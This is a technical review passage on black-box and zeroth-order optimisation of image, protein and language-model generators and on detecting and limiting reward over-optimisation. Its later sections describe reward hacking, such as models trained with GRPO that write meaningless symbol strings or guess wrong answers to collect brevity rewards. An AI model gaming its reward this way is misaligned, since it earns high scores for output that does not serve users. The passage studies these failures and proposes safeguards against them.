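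A vector of 16,384 ones also has length 128, so checking the length is not enough. Tang and colleagues therefore split the vector into pairs of entries and compute the average pair and the covariance matrix of the pairs. For Gaussian noise, the average is close to zero and the covariance matrix is close to the identity. They repeat the test on random reorderings of the vector, since shuffling Gaussian noise leaves its distribution unchanged. They then use standard inequalities to compute upper bounds on the probability of the deviations, and use the logarithms of these bounds as a penalty in the objective.

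With the brightness reward, the penalty kept pictures closer to their prompts at the same reward. When the reward was a learned aesthetic score, the penalty stopped the pictures' scores on two other models of human preference, HPS v2 and PickScore, from falling as the aesthetic score rose.

### ZeNO step by step

ZeNO, the gradient-free method from Kim and colleagues, has no such penalty. It keeps the noise close to Gaussian through the form of its perturbations and by fixing the vector's length:

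1. Draw a starting vector $z$ from the standard normal distribution.
2. Draw $N$ perturbations $\varepsilon_i$ and form $z_i=\sqrt{1-\beta}\,z+\sqrt{\beta}\,\varepsilon_i$. The main experiments use $\beta=0.01$. The factor $\sqrt{1-\beta}$ keeps the variance of the entries at 1.
3. Generate a picture from each $z_i$ and score it, which gives $r_1,\dots,r_N$ with mean $\bar r$.
4. Compute $u=\frac1N\sum_i(r_i-\bar r)\,\varepsilon_i$.
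5. Draw fresh noise $\varepsilon$ and set $z\leftarrow\sqrt{1-\beta}\,z+\sqrt\beta\,\varepsilon+\eta u$, with step size $\eta=1.5$.
6. Rescale $z$ to length $\sqrt d$, since adding $\eta u$ changes the length, and return to step 2.

With 16 perturbations and 200 iterations, as in the main experiments, one finished picture takes 3,200 generated ones.

Because ZeNO does not normalise the scores, the effect of $\eta$ depends on the reward's scale. If $s_R$ is the standard deviation of the 16 scores, the reward-guided move $\eta u$ is about $3.75\,s_R$ times as long as the fresh noise in step 5. When $s_R = 0.1$, the fresh noise is nearly three times as long as the reward-guided move.

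### The control problem behind the update

Kim and colleagues derive these steps from path-integral control, a theory of how to steer a randomly moving object with little effort. Without a reward, the noise vector follows an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, in which a pull towards zero balances constant random jolts. Vectors that start out standard normal then remain so. A controller may push the vector. It pays half the squared size of each push and receives the reward at the end. Up to a constant, the best push is

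$$u^*=\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{r/\lambda}\,\varepsilon\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{r/\lambda}\big]}$$

This is an average of the random jolts, each weighted by the exponential of the reward it leads to, so it requires no derivatives. A smaller $\lambda$ gives high rewards more weight. In the full theory, $r$ is the reward at the end of the run. ZeNO instead uses the reward after a single step, because simulating the rest of the run for every jolt would take a lot of computation and the effect of one jolt fades with time.

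Exponential weights make the estimate very noisy, so ZeNO replaces them with linear ones. Write $x=(r-\bar r)/\lambda$. For small $x$, $e^x\approx1+x$. The 1 drops out because the jolts average zero, which leaves

$$u^*\approx\frac1\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[(r-\bar r)\,\varepsilon\big]$$

The linear approximation $1+x$ is close to the exact weight $e^x$ only when the rewards vary little compared with $\lambda$. At $x=0.1$, the exact weight is 1.105 and the linear one is 1.1. At $x=-2$, they are 0.14 and $-1$, so a perturbation that should have almost no weight gets a strong negative one.

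The control problem also determines which noise vectors the method should favour. They follow the reward-tilted distribution

$$p^*(z)\propto p(z)\,e^{r(G(z))/\lambda}$$

where $p$ is the standard normal density. Noise that leads to high rewards becomes more likely, but remains subject to the original distribution. One way to sample from $p^*$ is Langevin dynamics, which repeatedly takes a small step up the slope of $\log p^*$ and adds random noise:

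$$z\leftarrow z+\frac\beta2\Big(-z+\frac1\lambda\nabla r\Big)+\sqrt\beta\,\varepsilon$$

The pull towards zero and the random noise match step 5 of ZeNO. By the smoothing identity, $\eta u$ averages about $\eta\sqrt\beta\,\nabla r$, so the reward terms match when $\lambda=\sqrt\beta/2\eta$. With ZeNO's settings, $\lambda$ is about 0.033, which makes a noise vector about 20 times as likely if its picture scores 0.1 points higher. The linear approximation then holds only if the 16 scores differ by much less than 0.033.

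If the scores vary more than that, $u$ still estimates the direction in which the smoothed reward increases, so ZeNO can improve the image. On DMD2, a one-step image generator, linear weights did substantially better than exponential ones, and the gap grew with the number of perturbations. When $\lambda$ is small, exponential weighting puts almost all the weight on the best perturbation, so the others contribute little.

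In practice ZeNO only approximates a sampler for $p^*$. Estimating $u$ from 16 perturbations adds extra random movement, and 200 updates are too few to remove the vector's dependence on its starting value.

### Results on images

The table gives PickScore, which comes from a reward model trained on people's choices between pairs of pictures. DMD2, SDXL-Turbo and LCM are one-step generators derived from Stable Diffusion XL. DFGAN is an older type of generator, tested here on descriptions of birds. ORIGEN and Ψ-Sampler, which use gradients, generated as many pictures as ZeNO and also needed backward passes.

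| Method | DMD2 | SDXL-Turbo | LCM | DFGAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No optimisation | 20.49 | 21.65 | 18.53 | 19.48 |
| Best-of-N | 22.29 | 23.08 | 20.65 | 21.33 |
| ORIGEN | 21.83 | 21.50 | 18.83 | 20.98 |
| Ψ-Sampler | 22.56 | 23.35 | 21.11 | 20.81 |
| ZeNO | 22.68 | 23.43 | 21.53 | 21.34 |

ZeNO has the highest score on every generator, but best-of-N achieves most of the gain. On DMD2, best-of-N gains 1.80 points and ZeNO gains 2.19, and on DFGAN the two methods are practically equal. If PickScore differences follow the Bradley–Terry formula, ZeNO's 0.39-point lead on DMD2 means people would prefer its picture to the best-of-N picture about 60% of the time.

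That estimate assumes PickScore is still accurate on pictures selected for a high PickScore. Kim and colleagues report the best score among the noise vectors of each run, and they use the same reward to guide the search and to score the result. Errors in PickScore can therefore raise the scores of both ZeNO and best-of-N.

The appendices do not settle this, because they include no separate measure of image quality. They do report the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct images a set effectively contains. It is 1 if all the images are identical and equals the number of images if they have nothing in common. The score fell slightly early in the run and then stayed level, so ZeNO does not seem to collapse onto a few images, although varied images can still be of poor quality.

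ZeNO also worked with GenEval, a benchmark that uses an object detector to check whether a picture contains what the prompt describes. This reward has no usable gradient. The table shows scores for prompts that specify the number of objects or their relative position.

| Method | DMD2, counting | DMD2, position | SDXL-Turbo, counting | SDXL-Turbo, position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No optimisation | 0.163 | 0.090 | 0.513 | 0.250 |
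| Best-of-N | 0.838 | 0.840 | 0.925 | 0.900 |
| ZeNO | 0.950 | 0.760 | 0.963 | 0.680 |

Best-of-N did better than ZeNO on position, by 22 percentage points on SDXL-Turbo. Kim and colleagues attribute this to how much ZeNO depends on its starting point. If the first picture has the dog on the wrong side of the chair, small changes to the noise probably leave it there. All 16 perturbed pictures then fail, and if their scores tie, $u$ is zero and the vector drifts at random. Best-of-N instead tries thousands of unrelated layouts. One remedy is to spend part of the budget on best-of-N and start ZeNO from the winner.

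### A toy test against gradients

Kim and colleagues compared ZeNO with gradient updates in two dimensions, using a generator whose outputs form three clusters, each with its own reward. They computed the share of samples that would fall in each cluster under the reward-tilted distribution.

| | Cluster 1 | Cluster 2 | Cluster 3 | KL divergence from target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 0.139 | 0.673 | 0.188 | – |
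| ZeNO | 0.140 | 0.700 | 0.160 | 0.003 |
| Gradient updates | 0.412 | 0.384 | 0.204 | 0.248 |

The gradient updates tended to stop at nearby clusters and gave a lower average reward than no optimisation. Larger steps helped only slightly.

The test shows that local gradients can be misleading, but it is weak evidence about image generators. Sixteen perturbations cover every direction well in two dimensions, but in 16,384 dimensions the cosine between ZeNO's estimate and the gradient is only about 0.03. The gap in KL divergence may also come partly from the random noise that ZeNO adds at each step. Kim and colleagues describe the alternative only as first-order gradient updates, and without added noise these would not sample from the target even with perfect gradients.

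ORIGEN's results on real generators are also hard to interpret. On SDXL-Turbo, its pictures had a lower PickScore than unoptimised ones. This is odd if the figure is the best score from each run, because the best of many noise vectors should rarely score below a single random one.

### Proteins

For proteins, the generator produces a backbone, which is the protein's chain without its side groups. The generator's input noise is a random position and orientation for each amino acid. ZeNO perturbs the positions with normally distributed noise and the orientations with small random rotations. Here it limits the size of each update instead of shrinking the current values.

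The reward estimates whether some amino-acid sequence would fold into the backbone. One network, ProteinMPNN, proposes sequences, and another, ESMFold, predicts how each would fold. The backbone counts as designable if the best prediction lies within 2 ångströms of it. The reward therefore depends on learned networks, although they were not trained on human preferences. It does not replace a laboratory test.

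Kim and colleagues report that 35% of backbones from a one-step generator called RMF were designable without optimisation, and 82% when the generator took five steps. With ZeNO and a single step, 90% were designable for the medium-sized version and 53% for the small one. The step count excludes ZeNO's search, which runs the generator and both networks many times. On a clustering measure of backbone variety, the paper lists 3.00 for ZeNO and between 0.54 and 0.68 for all other entries, so these numbers are probably on different scales. A second measure of variety, the average similarity between backbones, barely changed.

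A later test by three of the same researchers found a much smaller effect. Using 480 reward evaluations per protein, ZeNO raised the designable share from 15% to 28% on the medium version and from 29% to 40% on the large one. The starting values also differ between the papers, so their settings probably differed, and the 90% may not carry over to other settings.

### LeNO learns the correction once

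ZeNO repeats its search for every picture. LeNO, which Kim and colleagues introduced in the paper with that later test, instead trains a network to predict a good change to the noise. For a starting vector $z$ and prompt $c$, the network outputs a correction $\mu_\theta(z,c)$, and LeNO computes

$$a=\eta\,\mu_\theta(z,c)+\sigma\varepsilon,\qquad z'=\|z\|\,\frac{z+a}{\|z+a\|}$$

with $\eta=0.3$ and $\sigma=0.2$ for images. The new vector $z'$ has the same length as $z$ and goes into the unchanged generator.

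For each prompt and starting vector, training draws 32 random values of $a$, scores the resulting pictures and converts the scores to z-scores within the group. A version of GRPO then makes the higher-scoring values more likely. For a single group, the first update to the correction is proportional to a zeroth-order gradient estimate. The generator and reward model can remain black boxes, but training backpropagates through the correction network, which has the same architecture as the generator plus low-rank adapters, so LeNO saves less memory than ZeNO.

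The correction has to depend on the starting noise, because no single change to the noise improves every picture. When Kim and colleagues gave the network a fixed dummy vector in place of $z$, the reward soon stopped improving.

#### A KL penalty for a deterministic generator

Since the usual KL penalty is not available for a deterministic generator, LeNO limits the change in the noise distribution instead, using the bound

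$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q_\theta\,\|\,p)\le\frac{\eta^2}{2\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}\,\|\mu_\theta(z,c)\|^2$$

where $q_\theta$ is the distribution of the corrected noise and $p$ the standard normal distribution. If $\mu_\theta$ is zero, $a$ is pure noise. Adding it and restoring the length gives a vector with a uniformly random direction and the original length, which is again standard normal. Any departure from $p$ must therefore come from $\mu_\theta$. The right-hand side is the KL divergence between the values of $a$ with and without the correction, and applying the same rescaling to both cannot increase it. Nor can the generator, so the bound also covers the distribution of pictures.

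The bound can be very loose. With LeNO's settings it equals $1.125\,\mathbb{E}\|\mu_\theta\|^2$. If each of the 16,384 entries of $\mu_\theta$ has a typical size of 0.1, the bound is 184, although the correction is only 3% as long as the noise vector. A correction that rotated every vector by the same angle would leave the distribution exactly Gaussian, but the bound would still be positive.

It may still be useful as a penalty. The score from ImageReward, another learned model of human preference, rose by 0.25 with a penalty weight of 0.01, by 0.19 without the penalty, and by 0.01 with a weight of 1. The first two gains have reported uncertainties of about 0.1, so only the harm from a very large weight is clear.

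#### Costs and held-out results

The next table compares methods on SDXL-Turbo. For each reward, Kim and colleagues separately trained LeNO and HyperNoise, a similar method that uses reward gradients. The evaluation count for these two methods includes one pass through the correction network.

| Method | Evaluations per picture | Aesthetic score | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No optimisation | 1 | 5.339 | 21.932 | 0.761 |
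| HyperNoise | 2 | 5.382 | 21.951 | 0.939 |
| LeNO | 2 | 5.460 | 22.715 | 1.019 |
| LeNO with best of 50 | 100 | 5.952 | 23.191 | 1.444 |
| Best-of-N | 800 | 5.714 | 22.993 | 1.201 |
| ZeNO | 800 | 5.750 | 23.038 | 1.260 |
| Ψ-Sampler | 800 | 5.945 | 23.182 | 1.421 |

LeNO achieves 71% of ZeNO's gain in PickScore, but only 29% of its gain in the aesthetic score. Choosing the best of 50 LeNO-corrected pictures beats every method that uses 800 evaluations. The table doesn't include best-of-100 without LeNO, so it doesn't show how much of that gain comes from the correction.

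These results also weaken the case for ZeNO. Its lead over best-of-N is tiny on the first two rewards, and Ψ-Sampler, which uses gradients, beats it on all three. ZeNO had only a quarter of its original budget, which left less time to improve on its starting point, but the comparison still favours gradients when the reward is differentiable and fits in memory.

Training LeNO requires many reward evaluations. For images, 5,000 training steps with 16 prompts per step and 32 pictures per prompt take about 2.6 million pictures, enough for ZeNO to optimise 3,200 images at 800 evaluations each. For proteins, training took 36,000 reward evaluations, as many as ZeNO needs for 75 proteins. Once trained, LeNO needs no reward evaluations, and it produced a slightly higher share of designable backbones than ZeNO, reaching 31% on the medium version and 42% on the large one.

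Unlike the original ZeNO paper, the LeNO paper includes metrics that were not used in training. Kim and colleagues trained LeNO for another generator, SANA-Sprint, on a weighted sum of four learned rewards and tested it on GenEval. The average GenEval score rose from 0.67 to 0.70, while HyperNoise scored 0.71. The counting score rose from 0.60 to 0.66, but the position score rose only from 0.40 to 0.41.

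On SDXL-Turbo, training on any one of the three rewards in the table also raised the other two. Two separate measures of image quality also rose, and the variety of pictures for a given prompt stayed within about 2% of its original level or increased. These results are better evidence of real improvement than the training score alone, but the quality and variety tests stop after 800 training steps, and over-optimisation might only appear later. No human raters compared the pictures.

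### When only the reward is a black box

A developer may have the generator's weights but access the reward model only through a service that returns scores. ZeNO would treat the whole system as a black box, even though the developer could backpropagate through the generator. Tang and colleagues compare three ways to handle this case in their method, DNO.

DNO optimises both the initial noise of a 50-step diffusion model and the random noise added at each step, so it adjusts about 50 times as many numbers as a method that changes only the initial noise. The first approach, ZO-SGD, perturbs all of this noise and estimates the gradient from the scores alone.

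The second, Hybrid-1, adds random noise to the finished picture and uses the changes in score to estimate how the reward depends on the pixels. It then backpropagates this estimate through the generator. Its weakness is that the reward model must score grainy pictures unlike those in its training data.

Hybrid-2 avoids such pictures by perturbing the input noise and generating a new picture each time. With $x=G(z)$ the current picture and $\sigma$ the perturbation scale, it computes

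$$h=\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^K\big[r(G(z+\sigma\varepsilon_i))-r(x)\big]\,\big[G(z+\sigma\varepsilon_i)-x\big]$$

and backpropagates $h$ through the generator. Each difference between two pictures counts in proportion to the change in score that came with it.

Tang and colleagues describe $h$ as roughly proportional to the gradient of the reward with respect to the picture, but comparing the update with the plain one-sided zeroth-order estimate $\hat g$ explains more about why the method works. Let $A$ be the matrix of derivatives of the picture with respect to the noise. For small perturbations, the picture changes by $\sigma A\varepsilon_i$, and backpropagation multiplies $h$ by $A^\top$, which gives $\sigma^2A^\top A\,\hat g$. Multiplying by $A^\top A$ shrinks the estimate along noise directions that barely change the picture, which removes much of the error if there are many such directions.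 The update still points uphill on average, because $g^\top A^\top A\,g=\|Ag\|^2$ is never negative.

In tests that gave each method equal time to estimate gradients, Hybrid-2 improved fastest and reached the highest final score on two rewards: how small a picture becomes under JPEG compression, and the learned aesthetic score with its gradient withheld. ZO-SGD was slowest on both. Hybrid-1 did poorly on the aesthetic score, as one would expect if the reward model scores grainy pictures unreliably. Optimising with the true aesthetic gradient took far fewer steps than any of the three methods. These tests left out the Gaussian penalty and measured only the reward being optimised.

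### RLR mixes backpropagation with perturbation

*Zeroth-order Informed Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Model* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents the recursive likelihood ratio (RLR) method, which also combines the two kinds of estimate but tunes the generator's weights. RLR is designed for diffusion models with many random steps. Full backpropagation through 50 steps of Stable Diffusion 1.4 would take about a terabyte of memory, so developers often backpropagate through only the last few steps. This biases the gradient because it ignores how the weights act in earlier steps.

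RLR adds up three gradient estimates that cover different steps. For the last step, it backpropagates through the reward model and the generator, which requires a differentiable reward. For a randomly chosen stretch of $h$ steps, it uses what Ren and colleagues call a half-order estimate. The generator adds normal noise $\sigma_j\varepsilon_j$ at the end of the stretch. By the smoothing identity, the final reward times $\varepsilon_j/\sigma_j$ estimates the gradient of the expected reward with respect to the unfinished picture at that point, without differentiating any later step. Backpropagating this estimate through only the $h$ steps gives a gradient for the weights. For the remaining steps, RLR perturbs the weights themselves, which needs no backward pass.

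Ren and colleagues prove that the sum is unbiased, although perturbing the weights makes it unbiased for a smoothed objective rather than the original one. They also removed parts of the method to measure what each contributes. The table gives ImageReward scores for Stable Diffusion 1.4 on prompts not used in training. These scores are on a different scale from the one above.

| Method | ImageReward |
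|---|---|
| Untuned model | 32.90 |
| DDPO, a policy gradient | 52.06 |
| AlignProp, truncated backpropagation | 67.18 |
| RLR, last step only | 60.07 |
| RLR, last step and half-order part | 63.85 |
| RLR, last step and weight perturbations | 68.35 |
| RLR, all three parts | 76.55 |

Adding weight perturbations to the last-step gradient raised the score more than adding the half-order part did, even though weight perturbations give the noisiest of the three estimates. This may be because they cover nearly all the steps, while the half-order part covers only a few. The same reward models were used for training and testing, so the table shows that RLR optimises a learned reward well, but not that people would prefer its pictures.

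The version that appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, *Half-order Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Model*, is named after the half-order estimate. That estimate depends on random noise between the generator's steps, so it cannot help with the one-step generators that ZeNO and LeNO improve.

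## Detecting and limiting over-optimisation of the reward model

Because the training score keeps rising during over-optimisation, a developer needs a second measurement that the optimiser does not use.

### Curves of score against distance

In 2023 Gao, Schulman and Hilton introduced a way to study over-optimisation without paying for human ratings throughout every run. They used a trusted "gold" reward model in place of human raters and trained a second reward model, the proxy, on its preferences. They then optimised against the proxy and plotted both models' scores against KL divergence from the original system. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), the gap between the two scores grew with optimisation and followed predictable formulas. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that the gold score can eventually fall.

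A small example shows the shape of the curves. Suppose a model's answer lengths follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 100 words, and tuning shifts only the mean. A shift of $k$ standard deviations gives a KL divergence of $k^2/2$. Let the reward model's average score rise by $0.3k$. Let the true objective change by $0.2k-0.1k^2$, because some extra detail helps users but padding does not.

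| Extra words | KL divergence | Change in score | Change in true objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5 | +0.3 | +0.1 |
| 200 | 2.0 | +0.6 | 0 |
| 300 | 4.5 | +0.9 | −0.3 |

The best model is the one with 100 extra words, but the score rises steadily past that point.

Retraining the reward model on fresh human feedback can slow over-optimisation, but *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* describes smaller gains with each round. Citing earlier work, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) note in *Multi-Reward Hacking* that a KL penalty can fail if the reward model occasionally makes enormous errors. Suppose the original model writes a certain string once in a million answers, and the reward model mistakenly gives it 10,000 points. Raising the string's frequency to one in a thousand adds about 10 points to the average score but produces a KL divergence of only about 0.006. Capping the reward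 model's scores prevents this.

Li and colleagues also show that over-optimisation can occur even when every part of the score is sensible. They trained language models with GRPO on mathematics and programming, adding a second rule-based reward, such as a point for brevity, to the reward for correctness. One model, asked for the remainder when $46^{925}$ is divided by 21, gave a wrong answer in eight tokens. Guessing always earns the brevity point, while careful reasoning only sometimes earns the correctness point, so guessing can score higher overall.

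Giving brevity less weight delayed the collapse in correctness but did not prevent it, and a weight that was safe for one model size failed for another. The proposed remedy is to reward brevity only when the answer is correct. With this rule, Qwen3-4B solved 58.1% of problems at least once in four attempts, compared with 22.0% when the two rewards were added together. Its answers were also 44% shorter than after training on correctness alone. A developer using a learned reward model would have to choose a minimum quality score to use in place of correctness.

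### Do evolution strategies exploit rewards less?

Qiu and colleagues base their claim of less reward hacking on an experiment that tuned Qwen2.5-7B to give short answers. Each prompt came with a shortest correct answer, such as "Red" for a request to name a primary colour. The reward was the negative of the difference in length between this answer and the model's. It was a rule, not a learned reward model, and it ignored meaning, so any three-character string earned as much as "Red".

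They ran each setting four times for 1,000 updates, then tested the models on new prompts, sampling 20 answers to each. The table gives means and standard deviations across runs. The rewards are positive, so they must be a rescaled version of the rule. For GRPO, $\beta$ is the weight of the KL penalty. The evolution strategies (ES) had no KL penalty.

| Method | Reward | KL divergence | Nonsense answers |
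|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, β = 0 | 0.867 ± 0.054 | 0.861 ± 0.614 | In some runs |
| GRPO, β = 0.01 | 0.871 ± 0.060 | 1.354 ± 0.873 | In some runs |
| GRPO, β = 0.0167 | 0.911 ± 0.038 | 1.591 ± 0.811 | None seen |
| GRPO, β = 0.0464 | 0.881 ± 0.062 | 1.384 ± 1.187 | None seen |
| ES, σ = 0.001 | 0.889 ± 0.004 | 0.274 ± 0.096 | None seen |
| ES, σ = 0.0015 | 0.919 ± 0.008 | 0.813 ± 0.212 | None seen |

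In some GRPO runs with little or no penalty, the model learned to write short strings of meaningless symbols. Qiu and colleagues left these runs out of the averages, so the first two rows cover only runs without reward hacking. This may be why GRPO seems to stay closest to the original model when it has no penalty.

The best settings of the two methods have almost the same reward, 0.919 and 0.911. The difference in KL divergence, 0.81 against 1.59, is larger but only about twice its standard error. Evolution strategies were clearly more consistent between runs. They produced no nonsense in eight runs, but their true failure rate could still be as high as about 31%, and GRPO with a sufficient penalty also produced none in eight. The experiment suggests that evolution strategies can do without a penalty that GRPO needs on this task, so the developer would not have to tune $\beta$.

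KL divergence measures how far a tuned model has moved from the original, so it cannot show which method exploits the reward model less. Suppose one tuned model always answers "Red" where the original did so one time in five. Its KL divergence is $\log 5$, or about 1.6. Another model matches the original on nine prompts out of ten, but on the tenth it always writes a nonsense string that the original would have produced once in a million answers. Its average KL divergence is about 1.4, slightly lower, although only this model hacks the reward. Two optimisers can likewise reach the same KL divergence by changing the model in quite different ways.

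The result also may not carry over to learned reward models. Short nonsense is far from anything the original model would normally write. Any optimiser can easily find the small changes to ordinary behaviour that exploit typical flaws in a learned reward model, such as scoring long or flattering answers too highly.

#### Do hacked solutions have poor neighbours?

Qiu and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that GRPO samples every token at random, so it has many chances to find a symbol that earns an undeserved reward and then reinforce it. The other is that evolution strategies optimise the average score of many perturbed models, and models close to a hacked solution seldom score well.

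The second idea comes from *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator* (Lehman et al., 2017), which compared evolution strategies with ordinary finite differences. With large enough perturbations, evolution strategies favoured regions where the average score was high, and the resulting networks were more robust to changes in their weights. But in one toy problem, with a perturbation scale of $\sigma=0.002$, evolution strategies stopped at the first local peak, as finite differences did. Any protection therefore depends on the perturbation scale.

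Evolution strategies can favour a hacked solution over a genuine one even when the hacked solution's score falls more under perturbation. They optimise the smoothed score $J_\sigma(\theta)=J(\theta)-D(\theta)$, where $J(\theta)$ is the unperturbed score and $D(\theta)$ is the average loss under perturbation. Suppose a hacked solution scores 0.95 and loses 0.20, while a genuine one scores 0.80 and loses 0.15. The hacked solution has the higher smoothed score, 0.75 against 0.65, because its extra loss of 0.05 is smaller than its initial lead of 0.15.

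Evolution strategies can reach solutions whose neighbours in parameter space score poorly. Dailey and colleagues found this on Sudoku, where the model kept improving although all its perturbed copies scored worse than it did. They saw the same pattern in a second language model, OLMo 2 7B, and in a small image classifier. None of these tasks used a learned reward model, so the results do not test reward hacking.

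A direct test would apply perturbations of the size used in training to a GRPO model that has learned to write nonsense and to a model that is concise without writing nonsense. If only the first model's reward collapsed, that would support the explanation. The explanation applies at most to narrow exploits, because smoothing barely changes a broad error such as a bonus for length.

### Forgetting and weight drift

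A model can also get worse in ways that the reward neither encourages nor measures. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* tracks Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense sentence completion, while tuning the model on Countdown. With evolution strategies, Countdown accuracy levelled off after about 200 updates, but HellaSwag accuracy kept falling and ended about 10% below its best value. With GRPO, HellaSwag accuracy stayed stable. The comparison covers one model and one earlier skill, and GRPO had the advantage of a KL penalty.

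*Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* removes that advantage by comparing the two methods without a penalty. Qwen3-4B was trained on arithmetic puzzles, mathematics, chemistry and reading comprehension in turn. All four rewards were rule-based. The table shows the model's state after the last task. MMLU tests general knowledge, and IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions.

| Measure | Original model | Evolution strategies | GRPO |
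|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU accuracy | 77.5% | 73.8% | 78.3% |
| IFEval accuracy | 79.7% | 81.9% | 78.4% |
| Distance moved by the weights | – | 173 | 1.84 |
| Share of weights almost unchanged | – | 2.1% | 87.7% |

Training with evolution strategies reduced the model's general knowledge but made it slightly better at following instructions. On the first task, it changed the model's answers less than GRPO did, with a KL divergence of 0.21 against 0.38, which agrees with the conciseness experiment. But training on mathematics moved the model's chemistry answers by 0.62 under evolution strategies and by 0.01 under GRPO. Averaged over three random seeds, the drift on other tasks was 53% as large as the drift on the trained task under evolution strategies, compared with 23% under GRPO. The figure for evolution strategies varied widely between seeds, with a standard deviation of 41 percentage points.

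Weight distance is an equally poor way to compare exploitation. Evolution strategies moved the weights 94 times as far as GRPO did, but most of this movement was a random walk through directions that barely affected the task. Per unit of distance, moving the weights in GRPO's direction damaged general abilities more than moving them in the evolution strategies' direction or a random one.

With a learned reward model, forgetting can look like over-optimisation, because the score rises while users become less satisfied, even though the reward model may not be the cause. For z-scored updates, the developer can separate the two causes by adding normal noise to a copy of the original model. The noise is given the same standard deviation as the random part of the change in each weight, which is about $\alpha\sqrt{t/K}$ after $t$ updates, or 0.0031 for $\alpha=0.00075$, $K=30$ and 500 updates. If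 the noisy copy does as poorly as the tuned model on the held-out measure, random drift is enough to explain the decline. If it does as well as the original, the reward model is the more likely cause.

### Scores that rise and then fall

Sometimes the optimised score itself falls late in a run. Liang and colleagues tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on 100 grade-school mathematics problems, with correctness as the reward. Under fixed settings, accuracy on those same problems rose and then declined, both with evolution strategies at populations of 10, 20 and 30 and with GRPO at group sizes of 8, 12 and 30. Neither over-optimisation nor overfitting explains this decline, because under over-optimisation the score would have kept rising, and overfitting would not have lowered accuracy on the training problems.

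They attribute the decline to the random drift in their quadratic model. Let $x_t$ be the distance from the optimum along a direction with curvature $\lambda$. Each update shrinks this distance and adds noise:

$$x_{t+1}=(1-\alpha\lambda)\,x_t+\frac{\alpha\sigma}{\sqrt K}\,\varepsilon_t$$

For a small learning rate, the noise eventually lowers the score by about $\alpha\sigma^2/4K$ in each direction, regardless of the curvature $\lambda$, but the time this takes is proportional to $1/\alpha\lambda$. In their example, seven-eighths of the eventual loss comes from the weakly curved directions, where it builds up 20 times more slowly than in the strongly curved ones.

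The remedy is to restart from the peak with a smaller learning rate or a larger population. Replacing the reward model would not help. The two problems can occur together, though, so a developer who fixes the decline may then see the score rise while the true objective falls.

### Adding safeguards to a black-box score

Zeroth-order methods need only a number for each perturbed system, so a developer can build most safeguards into that number. The developer should add penalties that depend on an answer to that answer's score before averaging over prompts and normalising across the population. Most of the measured effects come from studies of policy gradients and image generators, because few studies have combined evolution strategies with learned reward models.

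#### KL and weight-distance penalties

To penalise KL divergence, the developer records the probability that the perturbed model gives each token it writes, then runs the reference model on the same text. With $q$ the reference model's probability for a token divided by the perturbed model's, Qiu and colleagues estimate the divergence at that token as

$$q-\log q-1$$

This estimate is never negative, and its average over sampled tokens equals the KL divergence. The developer sums it over the answer, multiplies by $\beta$ and subtracts the result from the reward model's score. The estimate is not valid for greedy decoding, because the tokens are not random samples. The developer can instead compute the divergence exactly at each position from both models' full token probabilities.

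Perturbing a model raises its KL divergence even if the perturbation points in a useful direction. Most of this increase is the same across the population, so subtracting the mean score removes that part.

A fixed $\beta$ may be too weak late in a run. *IR$^3$* (2026), a paper on finding and removing reward hacking, uses a multiplier that rises when a measure of hacking exceeds a ceiling and falls when the measure drops below it. The same rule works with a KL target. The developer should change $\beta$ only between updates, so that the same penalty applies to all the perturbed models in a population.

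A penalty on weight distance doesn't need to go through the scores at all, because its gradient is known exactly. After each update, the developer can move the weights a fraction $\gamma$ of the way back to their original values $\theta_0$:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\gamma(\theta-\theta_0)$$

For the 4-billion-weight model above, with $\gamma=0.01$, random drift would level off at about 62 units instead of reaching 194 after 500 updates. The pull also undoes 1% of the useful change at each update, and it requires a stored copy of the original weights. The strength of the constraint has to suit the optimiser. A hard limit of 5 units would rule out the first step of evolution strategies, which is 8.7 units long, but would never affect the GRPO run.

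One measured example of a KL penalty with a learned reward comes from image generation. Lee and colleagues developed DAV, which alternates between searching for high-scoring pictures and training the generator to produce them. They optimised an aesthetic score and used ImageReward as a separate check. The table includes DAS, which searches during generation without changing the generator's weights. A higher diversity score means the pictures differ more from each other.

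| Method | Aesthetic score | Diversity | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 5.40 | 0.65 | 0.90 |
| DRaFT | 7.22 | 0.46 | 0.19 |
| DAS | 7.22 | 0.65 | 1.07 |
| DAV | 8.04 | 0.53 | 0.95 |
| DAV with KL penalty | 6.99 | 0.58 | 1.13 |

With the penalty, DAV kept 60% of its aesthetic gain, regained some of the lost diversity and scored 0.18 higher on ImageReward. That rise is slightly less than DAV's standard deviation of 0.21, so it could be due to chance. DAV without the penalty might have done as well if Lee and colleagues had stopped it at an aesthetic score of 6.99.

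#### Ensembles of reward models

An ensemble scores each answer with several reward models and subtracts a penalty when they disagree:

$$r_{\text{safe}}(x,y)=\bar r(x,y)-c\,s_r(x,y)$$

where $\bar r$ and $s_r$ are the mean and standard deviation of the models' scores, and $c$ sets the caution. The aim is to avoid outputs unlike those in the training data, where separately trained models are more likely to differ.

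Each reward model has its own scale and adds its own constant for each prompt, so the developer should first subtract the score that each model gives to a fixed reference answer for the same prompt, then divide by that model's typical spread. Suppose three models then give the first answer 0.5, 0.6 and 0.4, and the second 1.6, 0.2 and 0.3. The second answer has the higher mean, 0.7 against 0.5. Subtracting $c$ times the standard deviation, with $c=0.5$, gives 0.45 for the first answer and 0.31 for the second, so the first ranks higher. The penalty must be calculated for each prompt before averaging over prompts, or disagreements in opposite directions will cancel.

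If all three models overrate long answers, their scores agree and the penalty has no effect. Li and colleagues cite evidence that ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it, because their members share systematic errors. Models trained on different comparisons and built from different language models should share fewer of these errors.

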